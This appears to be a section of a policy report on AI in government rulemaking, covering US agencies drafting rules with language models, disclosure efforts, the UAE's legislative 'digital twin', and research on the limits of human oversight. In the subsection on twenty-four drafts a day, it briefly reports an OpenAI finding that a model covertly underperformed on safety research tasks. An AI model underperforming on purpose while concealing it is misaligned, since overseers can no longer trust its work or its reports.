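The fourth may be weakening. *When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) explains that courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of its process, record and reasons, but that judges have recently become more willing to question the federal government's account. A judge who had read the notes of Zerzan's meeting might allow a challenger to ask some questions, but for most agencies no such notes have appeared in the newspapers.

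#### Does it matter who wrote the reasons?

Someone could accept all of Dooling's premises and still ask what harm has escaped review. Courts judge the reasons an agency gives, regardless of who or what wrote them. If the reasons are good and the evidence supports them, the rule is sound, and it is not obvious that anyone is worse off because Gemini wrote the preamble.

This reply is strong where the fault is in the text, but weaker as a defence of the whole system, because judicial review has depended on bad decisions being hard to justify. Ascher quotes Dooling as saying that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking". Staff who spend months trying to explain a weak proposal will often discover that it is weak.

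Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, makes a related prediction that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications rather than better decisions unless their incentives change. Suppose OSHA asked a model for one preamble defending a heat limit of 32°C and another defending 35°C. Both might well survive in court, since judges aren't supposed to choose between reasonable policies. Good lawyers could always have written both, but it would have taken them months, and someone would have had to decide which one was worth writing.

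Language models also help those who challenge regulations. A trade association or a small charity can now use them to check every claim in a 400-page preamble against the source it cites, which few could have afforded before. Courts will therefore probably see more of the plain errors in rules, but they will not get better at noticing when nobody made the decision behind a rule.

#### Contractors

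Agencies did not write all their own rules before AI, either. *Regulatory Body Shops* (2023), a working paper by Dooling and Rachel Potter, found that contractors review comments, do specialised research and write regulatory text. One agency employee told them that contractors do everything up to "pushing the big red policymaking button". If courts have tolerated this for years, a litigant might struggle to explain why using Gemini is worse than using a consulting firm.

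But contractors are a somewhat uneasy precedent. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, the published version, Dooling and Potter warn that relying on contractors can create conflicts of interest, weaken an agency's reasoning, deplete its staff and put its rules at legal risk. They also recognise that some agencies hire contractors because they lack enough staff. A department that has just lost 100 lawyers might defend its use of Gemini on the same grounds.

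A contractor leaves behind a contract and invoices, and a court can order its employees to explain what they did. Contractors are also expensive enough that an agency must choose which rules to hire one for. By contrast, an official with access to Gemini can draft fifty rules in a week without leaving any trace outside the department. Dooling argues that contractors had been gradually weakening the assumption that agencies control the writing of their rules, and that AI "undermines it completely". "Completely" seems too strong, since many officials will go on using models as they would use a junior colleague. But an outsider can't tell those officials from the ones who don't read the draft.

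### Attempts to find out

Disclosure is the natural remedy for secrecy, and lawyers have looked in existing law for a duty to disclose the use of AI. Ascher points out in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies must already reveal the critical facts and assumptions behind a proposal, but he concedes that this requirement may not cover every use of AI.

He suggests asking during the comment period, because an agency probably has to give a reasoned answer to a comment that makes a legal case for disclosure. Governing for Impact tried this with the civil service rule, asking the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI, what prompts it had entered, what output it had received and how staff had checked it. The digest of comments at the start of the final rule gives careful counts of the comments and their sentiment, but its only description of the method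 is that the agency "reviewed and analyzed" them.

According to the law firm Mintz (2025), the nonprofit Democracy Forward sued four agencies on 1 October 2025, including the Office of Personnel Management and HUD, over its requests for records about AI in rulemaking. It had made the requests that June and July, and alleges that the agencies acknowledged them but missed the legal deadline for answering.

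A request for records on an agency's use of AI can produce little. In March 2026, two groups asked the Environmental Protection Agency for records on its use of AI in assessing chemicals. According to *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), a press release from PEER, one of the two groups, the only relevant records the agency found were its AI inventory and a set of impact assessments. Agencies must complete these assessments before deploying AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on health, safety or rights. The EPA withheld the assessments as part of its internal deliberations, and the groups appealed in September. The request was about assessing chemicals rather than drafting rules, but an agency could give the same answer to someone who asked for the prompts used to draft a rule's preamble.

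Goodwin and Salem would start earlier, when the government buys the software. Agencies mostly buy AI through a fast procedure for commercial goods, which gives them little power to demand anything that other customers don't get, such as details of the training data. Without those details, Goodwin and Salem argue, an agency can't know whether a model has relied on factors that the law forbids. They want agencies to use a slower procedure that lets them negotiate for access. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed contract terms on matters including data control and ideological bias, and technology companies objected.

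Better contracts would be useful for auditing, but a judge would learn very little from a description of the training data about why a model recommended repealing a particular rule. Courts can't observe an official's thinking directly either, so they look at what the official considered and how the official explained the result. An agency can supply the same information about a model's work without knowing anything about its training.

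Public Citizen (2026) would prefer that the federal government not use AI in rulemaking at all. It accepts that this administration already does and that later ones probably will, so it also recommends ways to limit the harm. A general duty to disclose AI use would be one of the easier safeguards to adopt, but it could quickly become useless, because once most officials use a model for something, every preamble will contain the same disclosure. A litigant would learn much more from a short account of which parts a model drafted, what staff asked it to do, how they tested its comment summaries, and which of its recommendations they rejected. In the grants case, the list of rejected recommendations would have been the most revealing part, because the government could not point to any.

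## The United Arab Emirates' plan to link lawmaking to live monitoring

American agencies have mostly used language models for separate steps of rulemaking, such as sorting comments or drafting a preamble. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to connect the steps, so that data on how a law is working lead to proposals for changing it. This is probably the most complete plan any government has published for a feedback loop that includes writing laws.

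The Cabinet approved the project on 14 April 2025 and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office inside its secretariat to lead it. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, as saying that the system will track the daily impact of laws and "regularly suggest updates to our legislation". According to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), officials justified the project the next month by saying that the country's regulations had multiplied and that some were redundant or overlapped, which made them extremely hard to monitor and keep up to date.

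The government published a design for the plan in January 2026, in a white paper launched at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In November it approved a strategy for agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and a platform called FedAI, on which ministries can run it. In December it issued a decree-law, which is a law made by the executive rather than a legislature, on how federal bodies may use AI.

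### A live copy of the law

The centre of the design is a "unified regulatory digital twin". In engineering, a digital twin is a computer model of a physical object, such as a jet engine, that sensor data keep up to date. The Emirati version would model the legal system. The government's statements and an article by a law firm, Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, together describe a sequence like this:

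1. The twin brings together federal and local laws, court rulings and government procedures in a form that software can read.
2. Software searches them for gaps, conflicts and redundant provisions, and follows legal changes in other countries.
3. It drafts new provisions within limits that people set.
4. It simulates the effects of a draft on the economy and society.
5. Human legislators approve and issue the law.
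6. Software tracks the effects of the law in real time against defined measures.
7. Depending on the results, policymakers issue "targeted guidance" or make "local adjustments" to the law.

Unlike the software on Interstate 405, which can change only the toll, the Emirati software could propose changes to any part of a law's text, though a person would have to adopt them.

Searching for conflicts is the most plausible part of the plan, because the texts already exist and current language models are good at comparing them. But some conflicts are deliberate. The twin would include the rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, two financial zones that have their own commercial laws and courts so that they can differ from the rest of the country. Software that reported every difference would list many that nobody wants to fix, and a person would have to decide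 which ones are mistakes.

Simulation is much harder, since a model that imitates people well can still wrongly predict how a new rule would change their behaviour. Monitoring needs data that the texts of laws don't contain. The twin's copy of a road safety law can't show whether roads have become safer, so the government would also need figures from hospitals, the police and insurers.

The plan also covers enforcement. In May 2025 the Cabinet secretariat listed "immediately enforcing" laws as one element of the system, with direct connections to government databases that would make compliance automatic. UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes a twin linked to enforcement and the courts. Such a system could detect a violation, apply the penalty and use the result as evidence for changing the rule.

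### An imagined rule on gym refunds

An invented example shows where the important decisions would arise. Suppose gyms sell annual memberships and many customers move abroad before the year is over. The twin contains conflicting court rulings from two emirates on whether a gym may keep the rest of the fee. The software reports the conflict, along with government records showing 200 complaints a month.

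An official decides that the problem deserves a federal rule. The software drafts one that requires gyms to refund unused months within 30 days. It also lists three existing provisions that would have to change. A simulation predicts that complaints will fall by half, so officials set a target of 100 a month. Lawyers check the draft, and the government issues it.

Six months later, there are 300 complaints a month. The software reports that the rule is failing and suggests either issuing guidance on how to calculate refunds or amending the rule to shorten the deadline to 14 days.

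The rule may be working well. Suppose that 1,000 customers a month move away. Before the rule, 100 of them got a refund, 200 complained and 700 gave up. Now 700 get a refund and the other 300 complain, because they learned from the publicity around the rule that they had a right to the money. Refunds have risen sevenfold, but complaints, the measure that the system monitors, have also risen.

The system could just as easily make the opposite mistake, reporting success when complaints fell only because gyms had made complaining difficult. A better measure is the share of departing customers who get their money back on time, but the government could learn this only by surveying them or by looking at payment records, which would also reveal a great deal else about them.

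The choice of what to measure therefore matters more than the wording of the draft, and officials made that choice before the monitoring began. A minister who later sees a chart of rising complaints and two possible responses has the authority to reject both, but nothing in the material suggests that complaints are the wrong thing to measure.

Frequent changes could also make the gym rule harder to follow. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects clients to face faster regulatory shifts and closer oversight. If the deadline moved from 30 days to 14 and then to 21, gyms could break the rule by relying on an old version. *The Regulatory Frontier*, a different white paper that the UAE government helped write, recommended "predictable evolution" for this reason. The government could follow that advice by announcing at the start that it would review the deadline once a year.

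### What the safeguards leave open

In the white paper's "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop" framework, AI assists legislators and people remain the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision". The government has often repeated this principle. In UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), the minister who heads the Cabinet secretariat says that responsibility and authority "must always remain firmly human".

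The published summaries don't define a critical point. Approving the final text of a law must be one. It is less clear whether the term covers choosing complaints as the measure for the gym rule, deciding which conflicts to list first, or changing a deadline through a "local adjustment". Chowdhry interprets the white paper's principle as implying audit trails, kill switches and role-based authority, all of which would be useful.

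Another principle puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law". This is sensible, because a quick amendment that contradicts other laws creates more work. But a coherent law can still fail, and the gym rule, for example, would have been coherent with any deadline.

The white paper also proposes evaluating and piloting new uses of AI before the government deploys them. That could catch some of these problems early, depending on what counts as passing the pilot.

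The decree-law of December 2026 has more legal force. TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*, a radio station's report, lists its main provisions:

- Federal bodies may use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without amending each law separately, and they remain responsible for the results.
- AI systems may support analysis and recommendations but may not exercise discretionary powers, which leave the outcome to an official's judgment.
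- Each body must assess the risks of a system before and during its use.
- Human oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the type of use and the system's degree of autonomy.
- If AI plays a material role in preparing a decision or procedure, the body must disclose this to the people it legally affects, who keep their existing rights to object and appeal.

The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) summarises the law as requiring human review of AI-generated decisions, recommendations and procedures, which sounds stronger than proportionate oversight. If an official must review every output, somebody will read the gym amendment before it goes further. A ministry that only has to provide proportionate oversight could classify small amendments as low risk and check one in twenty. Hashem Al Ahdal, a lawyer who described the project in October 2025 as a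 "closed-loop system", recommended mandatory human review before any draft goes forward for approval, which the provisions in TAG 91.1's list don't clearly require.

The ban on exercising discretion is also hard to apply. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the discretion lay in the decision to average people's income, and the software then appeared only to do arithmetic. Under the Emirati law, a ministry could automate such a calculation if it classed it as non-discretionary. However, the duties to assess risk and disclose the use of AI would give people a better chance of finding the fault than Robodebt's victims had.

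It is unclear how the decree-law applies to lawmaking. A duty to notify the people affected by a decision makes sense when a ministry refuses someone a permit. But a new law can affect millions of people, and the listed provisions don't settle whether the government would have to disclose that software had proposed or drafted it. The decree-law covers federal bodies, while the twin is supposed to include the laws of the individual emirates.

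The Cabinet still has to issue the detailed rules. Since the Regulatory Intelligence Office is part of the Cabinet's secretariat, the Cabinet would be setting the limits on its own system. A new federal authority for AI and data might provide some independence from the Cabinet, but Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* explains that the authority's importance will depend on whether it gets powers to make rules, supervise or enforce.

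Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) cites experts who warned in June that governance has to move from policy documents into operational controls. For the gym rule, such a control could be software that blocks publication of an amendment until a named official has approved it and recorded a reason. The government could build this into the system now, before it has any amendments to publish.

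### Where the 70 percent comes from

The most widely repeated claim about the project is that AI will make lawmaking 70 percent faster. It appears to come from the Cabinet's April 2025 announcement. The Cabinet predicted that the system would reduce the time and effort needed for research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, and so speed up the legislative process "by up to 70 percent". It gave no baseline and did not explain how it reached the figure, and the system did not yet exist. A month later, officials still said that it "will be designed and built", and expected it to shorten the process from months to weeks.

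The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* quotes it accurately as "up to 70%". law.co.il's *UAE To Be the World’s First Country to Use AI to Recommend* (2025) omits "up to". The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) says officials expect the system to "automate 70% of lawmaking", which is a different claim, because a government could automate 70 percent of the work and still save little time if the drafts then waited months for a minister.

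Even the original wording is ambiguous. If a law now takes 40 weeks, cutting the time by 70 percent would reduce it to 12 weeks, while working 70 percent faster would reduce it to about 24.

The larger reduction would probably require more than faster drafting. Suppose research and drafting take 20 of the 40 weeks, and consultation and approval take the rest. Even if software did the research and drafting instantly, the law would still take 20 weeks. To reach 12, the government would have to cut eight weeks from consultation and approval, when people have their best chance to notice mistakes. This would make it harder to follow the principle that coherence comes before speed.

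### What exists so far

By early December 2026 the parts of the plan had reached very different stages:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Online library of federal laws and regulations | Working |
| Regulatory Intelligence Office | Approved in April 2025 |
| Digital twin, with drafting and monitoring | In development as of January 2026 |
| FedAI | Approved in November 2026 |
| Mira, an AI assistant for people who use government services | Planned for March 2027 |
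| Decree-law on AI in federal bodies | Issued, with detailed rules to follow |

The UAE Government's *Where to find UAE federal laws* describes a searchable library of more than 1,000 laws and regulations, where the public and companies can also review some drafts. The library could supply much of the text for the twin, but it doesn't measure what the laws achieve.

In its main announcements about the system, from April 2025 to January 2026, the government did not name any law or amendment that the system had helped produce. Officials may be testing the software on drafts without saying so, but a government that presents the project as a world first would have good reason to publicise the first law it produced. At Davos, Al Hammadi said that the UAE had updated 90 percent of its federal legislation. She described this update as the foundation for a system that the government was still developing,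 not as a result of the system.

FedAI, a different part of the government's programme, concerns how ministries do their daily work. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as a shared platform that saves each ministry from building its own. The first 17 partners include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reports that the Cabinet reviewed the plans for Mira at the same meeting on 25 November. If ministries start handling applications and complaints through FedAI, their records could become a main source of data for monitoring laws.

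The programme's headline target is to convert half of government operations, services and tasks to agentic AI within two years, according to Webindia123's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The target is hard to check without knowing what the government will count. A ministry with 100 procedures could convert the 50 simplest, which might account for nearly all of its cases or hardly any. A procedure could also count as converted even if an official still approved every result, so reaching the target wouldn't mean that AI ran half of the government. The end date is also unclear, because reports in August and November both gave the deadline as "within two years".

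The Cabinet secretariat wrote the white paper with the consultancy PwC and with Presight, a company in the Abu Dhabi AI group G42. Outside expertise is normal in such projects, and these companies probably know more than most ministries about what the software can do, but they also stand to gain if governments adopt the idea. PwC's *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* presents the white paper as a reference point for other governments and promotes the firm's legal services on the same page. The white paper is good evidence of what the government intends, but it isn't an independent assessment of whether the design will work.

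The United States is the closest comparison, since it has also tried using AI to review existing rules. The Treasury and DOGE tools were both intended to help remove rules. The Emirati design is more ambitious and in one respect better, because it is meant to identify missing provisions as well as unnecessary ones, and to keep measuring a law's effects after it changes. An American agency that repeals a regulation on a tool's advice may never learn what effect the repeal had. But the repeal normally has to go through notice and comment, and a court can review it. The Emirati announcements give much more detail about how the government will monitor the effects of its laws than about how outsiders could check the monitoring.

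## What human oversight requires and how automation weakens it

Both the American and Emirati plans keep a person in the process. Staff at the US Department of Transportation were to check Gemini's drafts, and the Emirati decree-law requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. How much protection that person provides depends on their place in the process and what they can do there.

### Where the person sits

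A person is *in the loop* if a decision can't take effect until they approve it. In Singapore, for example, officials review traffic speeds and announce each change to road charges themselves. A person is *on the loop* if software acts by itself while they watch and can step in. An operator in the control room of a toll road whose prices change every five minutes is in this position. If nobody approves or watches the decisions, people are *out of the loop*.

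*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a further position, *over the loop*, for someone who sets the objectives and reviews overall performance. Washington State's Transportation Commission holds this position for tolls on Interstate 405. It sets the toll range and reviews how the tolls are working, but no commissioner approves individual tolls.

Terms like "in the loop" describe a reviewer's place in the process, not how well they review. A benefits officer who approves 400 decisions in an eight-hour day is in the loop but has only 72 seconds for each decision. An auditor who spends the same day on 20 of them may well find more mistakes. Oversight is effective only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome.

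### Four conditions

A review can fail if the reviewer lacks information, time, expertise or authority. The police officers who checked variable speed camera records in England could drop a case, but they had nothing showing what limit the road sign had displayed. DOGE's plan to allow 12 minutes for each deregulatory proposal left too little time for even an excellent lawyer. A new employee with a week to review a draft may still not know the subject well enough to notice what it leaves out. A reviewer's authority can also be nominal, for example when approving takes one click but rejecting takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature.

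*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions that software makes alone, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but Green found three recurring ideas in them. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, must understand how it works, and must weigh all relevant information instead of relying on its answer.

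Understanding how the software works seems to help reviewers less than one would expect. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even wrong ones. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, found that explanations had no effect on trust. A reviewer probably gains more from independent evidence about the case, such as a payslip or a record of what the road sign showed, than from an explanation of the software's conclusion.

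### Twenty-four drafts a day

Automation most directly strains the time available for review. The Transportation Department's general counsel wanted a draft from Gemini in no more than 20 minutes. At that speed, one machine produces 24 drafts in an eight-hour day. Suppose a careful review takes 40 hours, which is plausible for a rule that runs to hundreds of pages. One day's drafts would then need 24 × 40 = 960 hours of review, or a full day's work for 120 people.

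The number of reviewers each drafter needs is the review time divided by the drafting time. If a draft takes 400 hours to write and 40 hours to review, one reviewer can keep up with ten people. A machine that writes a draft in 20 minutes needs 120 reviewers, and one that takes 10 minutes needs 240. Once review is the bottleneck, faster drafting lengthens the queue without increasing the number of rules that someone has read properly.

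Suppose a machine produces a draft in 20 minutes, and one reviewer needs a 40-hour week to review it carefully. No agency would run the machine all day, but the example shows the choices an agency faces when drafting is faster than review. It can produce fewer drafts, which with one reviewer means running the machine for 20 minutes a week. It can review each draft less carefully. If the same reviewer has to clear 24 drafts a day, each gets 20 minutes, less than 1 percent of the time that careful review takes. Or it can stop requiring a person to approve each draft. Less careful review is the easiest of these to do quietly, because a reviewer's signature doesn't show how long the review took.

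Software could also take over part of the review. If other models checked the citations, cross-references and test cases, and people needed only four hours per draft for the rest, a day's drafts would still occupy 12 reviewers. This is probably the most promising way to narrow the gap, provided the checking models don't miss the same errors as the drafting model. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested several configurations from one model family on a public-service task and cautions that agreement among them is not independent evidence.

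Speeding up drafting does not always speed up the whole job. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight officials in Colorado write follow-up questions for old unemployment claims. Each official alternated between weeks with a language model that drafted the questions and weeks without it. Across 788 sets of questions, the model saved an average of four seconds per set, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It sped up cases that were already quick, but on complex ones officials spent as much time editing the draft as they saved by not writing it.

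Reviewers who judged the quality of the questions without knowing which weeks they came from had no clear preference. All eight officials still called the tool useful, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a tool saves time. The model was small and is now dated, and a better one would produce questions that need less editing. But an official would still have to read the claim to know whether the questions were right.

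Some reviewers redo the software's work. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the marks, which is thorough but saves no time. They later proposed focusing on a subset, including tests with zero or full marks and those that a student might have failed because the AI graded too harshly.

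A finished text also doesn't show how much work went into it. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. A reviewer who sees only a fluent preamble can't tell whether the model read 300 studies or stopped at 30. To find out, the agency would have to log what the model searched for and opened, and occasionally have someone repeat part of the work.

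### How people respond to software's advice

People advised by software can follow it when it is wrong (automation bias) or ignore it when it is right (algorithm aversion). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance. Both conditions are common in government offices.

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) found both mistakes in the same people. They tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits such as food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers selected these suggestions in advance from language model output to set each chatbot's accuracy, which ranged from 53 to 100 percent.

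Working alone, the caseworkers answered 49 percent of the questions correctly. With chatbots that were at least 96 percent accurate, they answered 76 percent correctly, but they would have scored about 20 points higher by accepting every suggestion. On the questions where at least some participants saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38 percent of the time, and seeing a wrong suggestion lowered that by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, which most people could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds.

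The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. Years of experience made little difference to their scores. The test was harder than office work in one respect, because the researchers asked participants not to look anything up. It therefore measured how reviewers perform when they have authority but little independent information.

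Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied whether people defer to software more than they would to a human expert. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants assessed teachers using a prediction that contradicted other evidence. They followed the prediction about equally whether they believed it came from an algorithm or an expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whatever the prediction's source.

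A third experiment, with civil servants instead of members of the public, again found no special deference to the algorithm, and this time no difference by ethnicity. It took place soon after a scandal over discriminatory software in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made the officials more wary.

In the police experiment, officers tended to follow advice that matched their own intuition. This would help them resist faulty recommendations, but it would also lead them to reject sound ones that contradicted a prejudice. A larger experiment, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, also suggests that human oversight has limits. Participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either an ordinary, discriminatory AI or one designed to be fair, and they were just as likely to follow the first as the second, according to EU Policy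 Lab (2025), a unit of the European Commission. The fair version reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and human review did not prevent discrimination.

The best evidence for human review comes from child welfare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county's software gave them a risk score for each report, and for a time it miscalculated some scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval.

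The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from software with advice from a human expert, and people can trust both too much. Gosciak and colleagues compared advice from software with no advice. The reviewers also had different information. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could recognize a strange score. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had only the question and the suggestion. This fits the idea that reviewers catch errors when they have evidence of their own, although two studies are too few to establish it.

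*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or consists of controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. Real officials face backlogs, lawsuits and angry claimants, which could make them more careful or less. Researchers also have much more evidence on how people check a score or a short answer than on how they check a 200-page draft regulation.

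### When review makes decisions worse

Even a fairly good reviewer can lower accuracy if the software is better than they are. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer corrects 60 percent of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions:

| | Software wrong in 10% of cases | Software wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before review | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes that the reviewer corrects | 60 | 6 |
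| Correct decisions that the reviewer spoils | 18 | 20 |
| Mistakes after review | 58 | 24 |

The reviewer removes nearly half of the mistakes when checking the weaker software but more than doubles them when checking the better software. This reviewer reduces mistakes only when the software's error rate is above about 3 percent. The table counts all mistakes equally, which may be wrong. If the software's mistakes cut off someone's income and the reviewer's cost the state a few dollars each, it could be worth accepting 20 reviewer mistakes to prevent six software mistakes.

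Green thinks that real overrides mostly resemble the right-hand column. He cites studies that found that American judges often overrode software's advice to release defendants before trial, and were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports more mixed results. In one study, judges followed the software's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and in another, some judges did better than the algorithm. Discretion is therefore more valuable when some people use it than when others do, which is a problem for a policy that gives it to everyone in the same job.

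Frequent agreement with accurate software is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though official guidance sometimes treats it as a sign. If software is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything unread. A target for disagreement would only encourage reviewers to overturn good decisions. Solozobov (2026) points out in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that override logs can't distinguish a substantive review from a ceremonial one either.

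An agency could test whether human reviewers catch an automated system's mistakes by planting errors. If managers slipped 50 cases with known mistakes into the ordinary queue and the reviewers caught only five, the agency would learn that a reviewer's signature is weak evidence that a decision is correct. Airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

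Green's deeper objection is that a human reviewer can make bad software look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score has no purpose if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court needed a better reason to trust it than a judge's presence.

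A reviewer can also be blamed for a system's errors. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and later the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen the software.

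Unaided officials are not reliable either. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates that 44 percent of food stamp denials and 20 to 40 percent of decisions in a federal workers' compensation system are incorrect. Agencies should use their own staff and cases to compare officials using software with both officials alone and software alone, but few do.

### What discretion is worth

Automation can also remove judgment that was working well. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured the value of such judgment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose which plants to visit.

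Compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials used their own judgment, they concentrated on suspected offenders. Half of the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. Duflo and her co-authors used the experiment to fit a model of the regulator's choices. They estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

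The figure of three comes from simulations with that model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result. It also compares discretion with random selection, not with good software. The officials' information about pollution was poor, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The American workplace study by Johnson and colleagues likewise compared statistical targeting with largely random selection, so neither study tested officials' judgment against a model directly.

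Discretion helps inspectors in Gujarat but often misleads American judges, and one likely reason is feedback. An inspector who suspects a plant takes a sample and soon learns whether the suspicion was right, whereas a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble. If this is the explanation, agencies should be most reluctant to automate judgments that officials regularly test, especially where those judgments draw on things no database records, such as a neighbour's complaint or a manager who seemed anxious to end the visit.

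### What the law requires

The best-known legal right to human involvement is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

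Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities say an agency can't avoid the rule through a token gesture, such as having someone click "approve", though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score, so a system can fall under Article 22 even when a person takes the last step.

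Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that this oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, which makes failures hard to prove. Showing that software misled a reviewer requires establishing what the right decision would have been, and in hiring, for example, people disagree about what is fair. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, concludes that both laws contain too little about the quality of oversight.

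Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave most decisions with significant effects entirely to software, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so having someone simply click to approve it is not enough. In practice, human review moves from before the decision to after it, and happens only if the affected person asks.

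The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Its current guidance is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office sent to agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, train the staff who use them, and provide suitable human oversight. Affected people should have access to timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases, and a later administration can replace the memorandum without Congress's approval.

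These protections mainly cover decisions about individuals. A mother whose benefit stops can invoke Article 22, but a gym owner subject to a new refund rule can't use it to demand that a person write the rule. American agencies could argue that a model that drafts a preamble is not the principal basis for a decision about anyone. The 24 drafts a day therefore fall largely outside the laws on automated decisions, and an outsider has to rely on ordinary rulemaking law.

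### Alternatives to approving every case

Green would move most of the scrutiny to the time before an agency adopts a system. The agency would have to publish its reasons for using the software, with evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the agency proposes, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology after a public meeting. Green would accept mostly automated decisions where little discretion is needed and the software is trustworthy, but would have people decide alone where much discretion is needed and the software is poor.

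Advance approval can't ensure that human oversight will keep working, because people's behaviour changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. An agency would need to keep measuring how people use the software after it is introduced.

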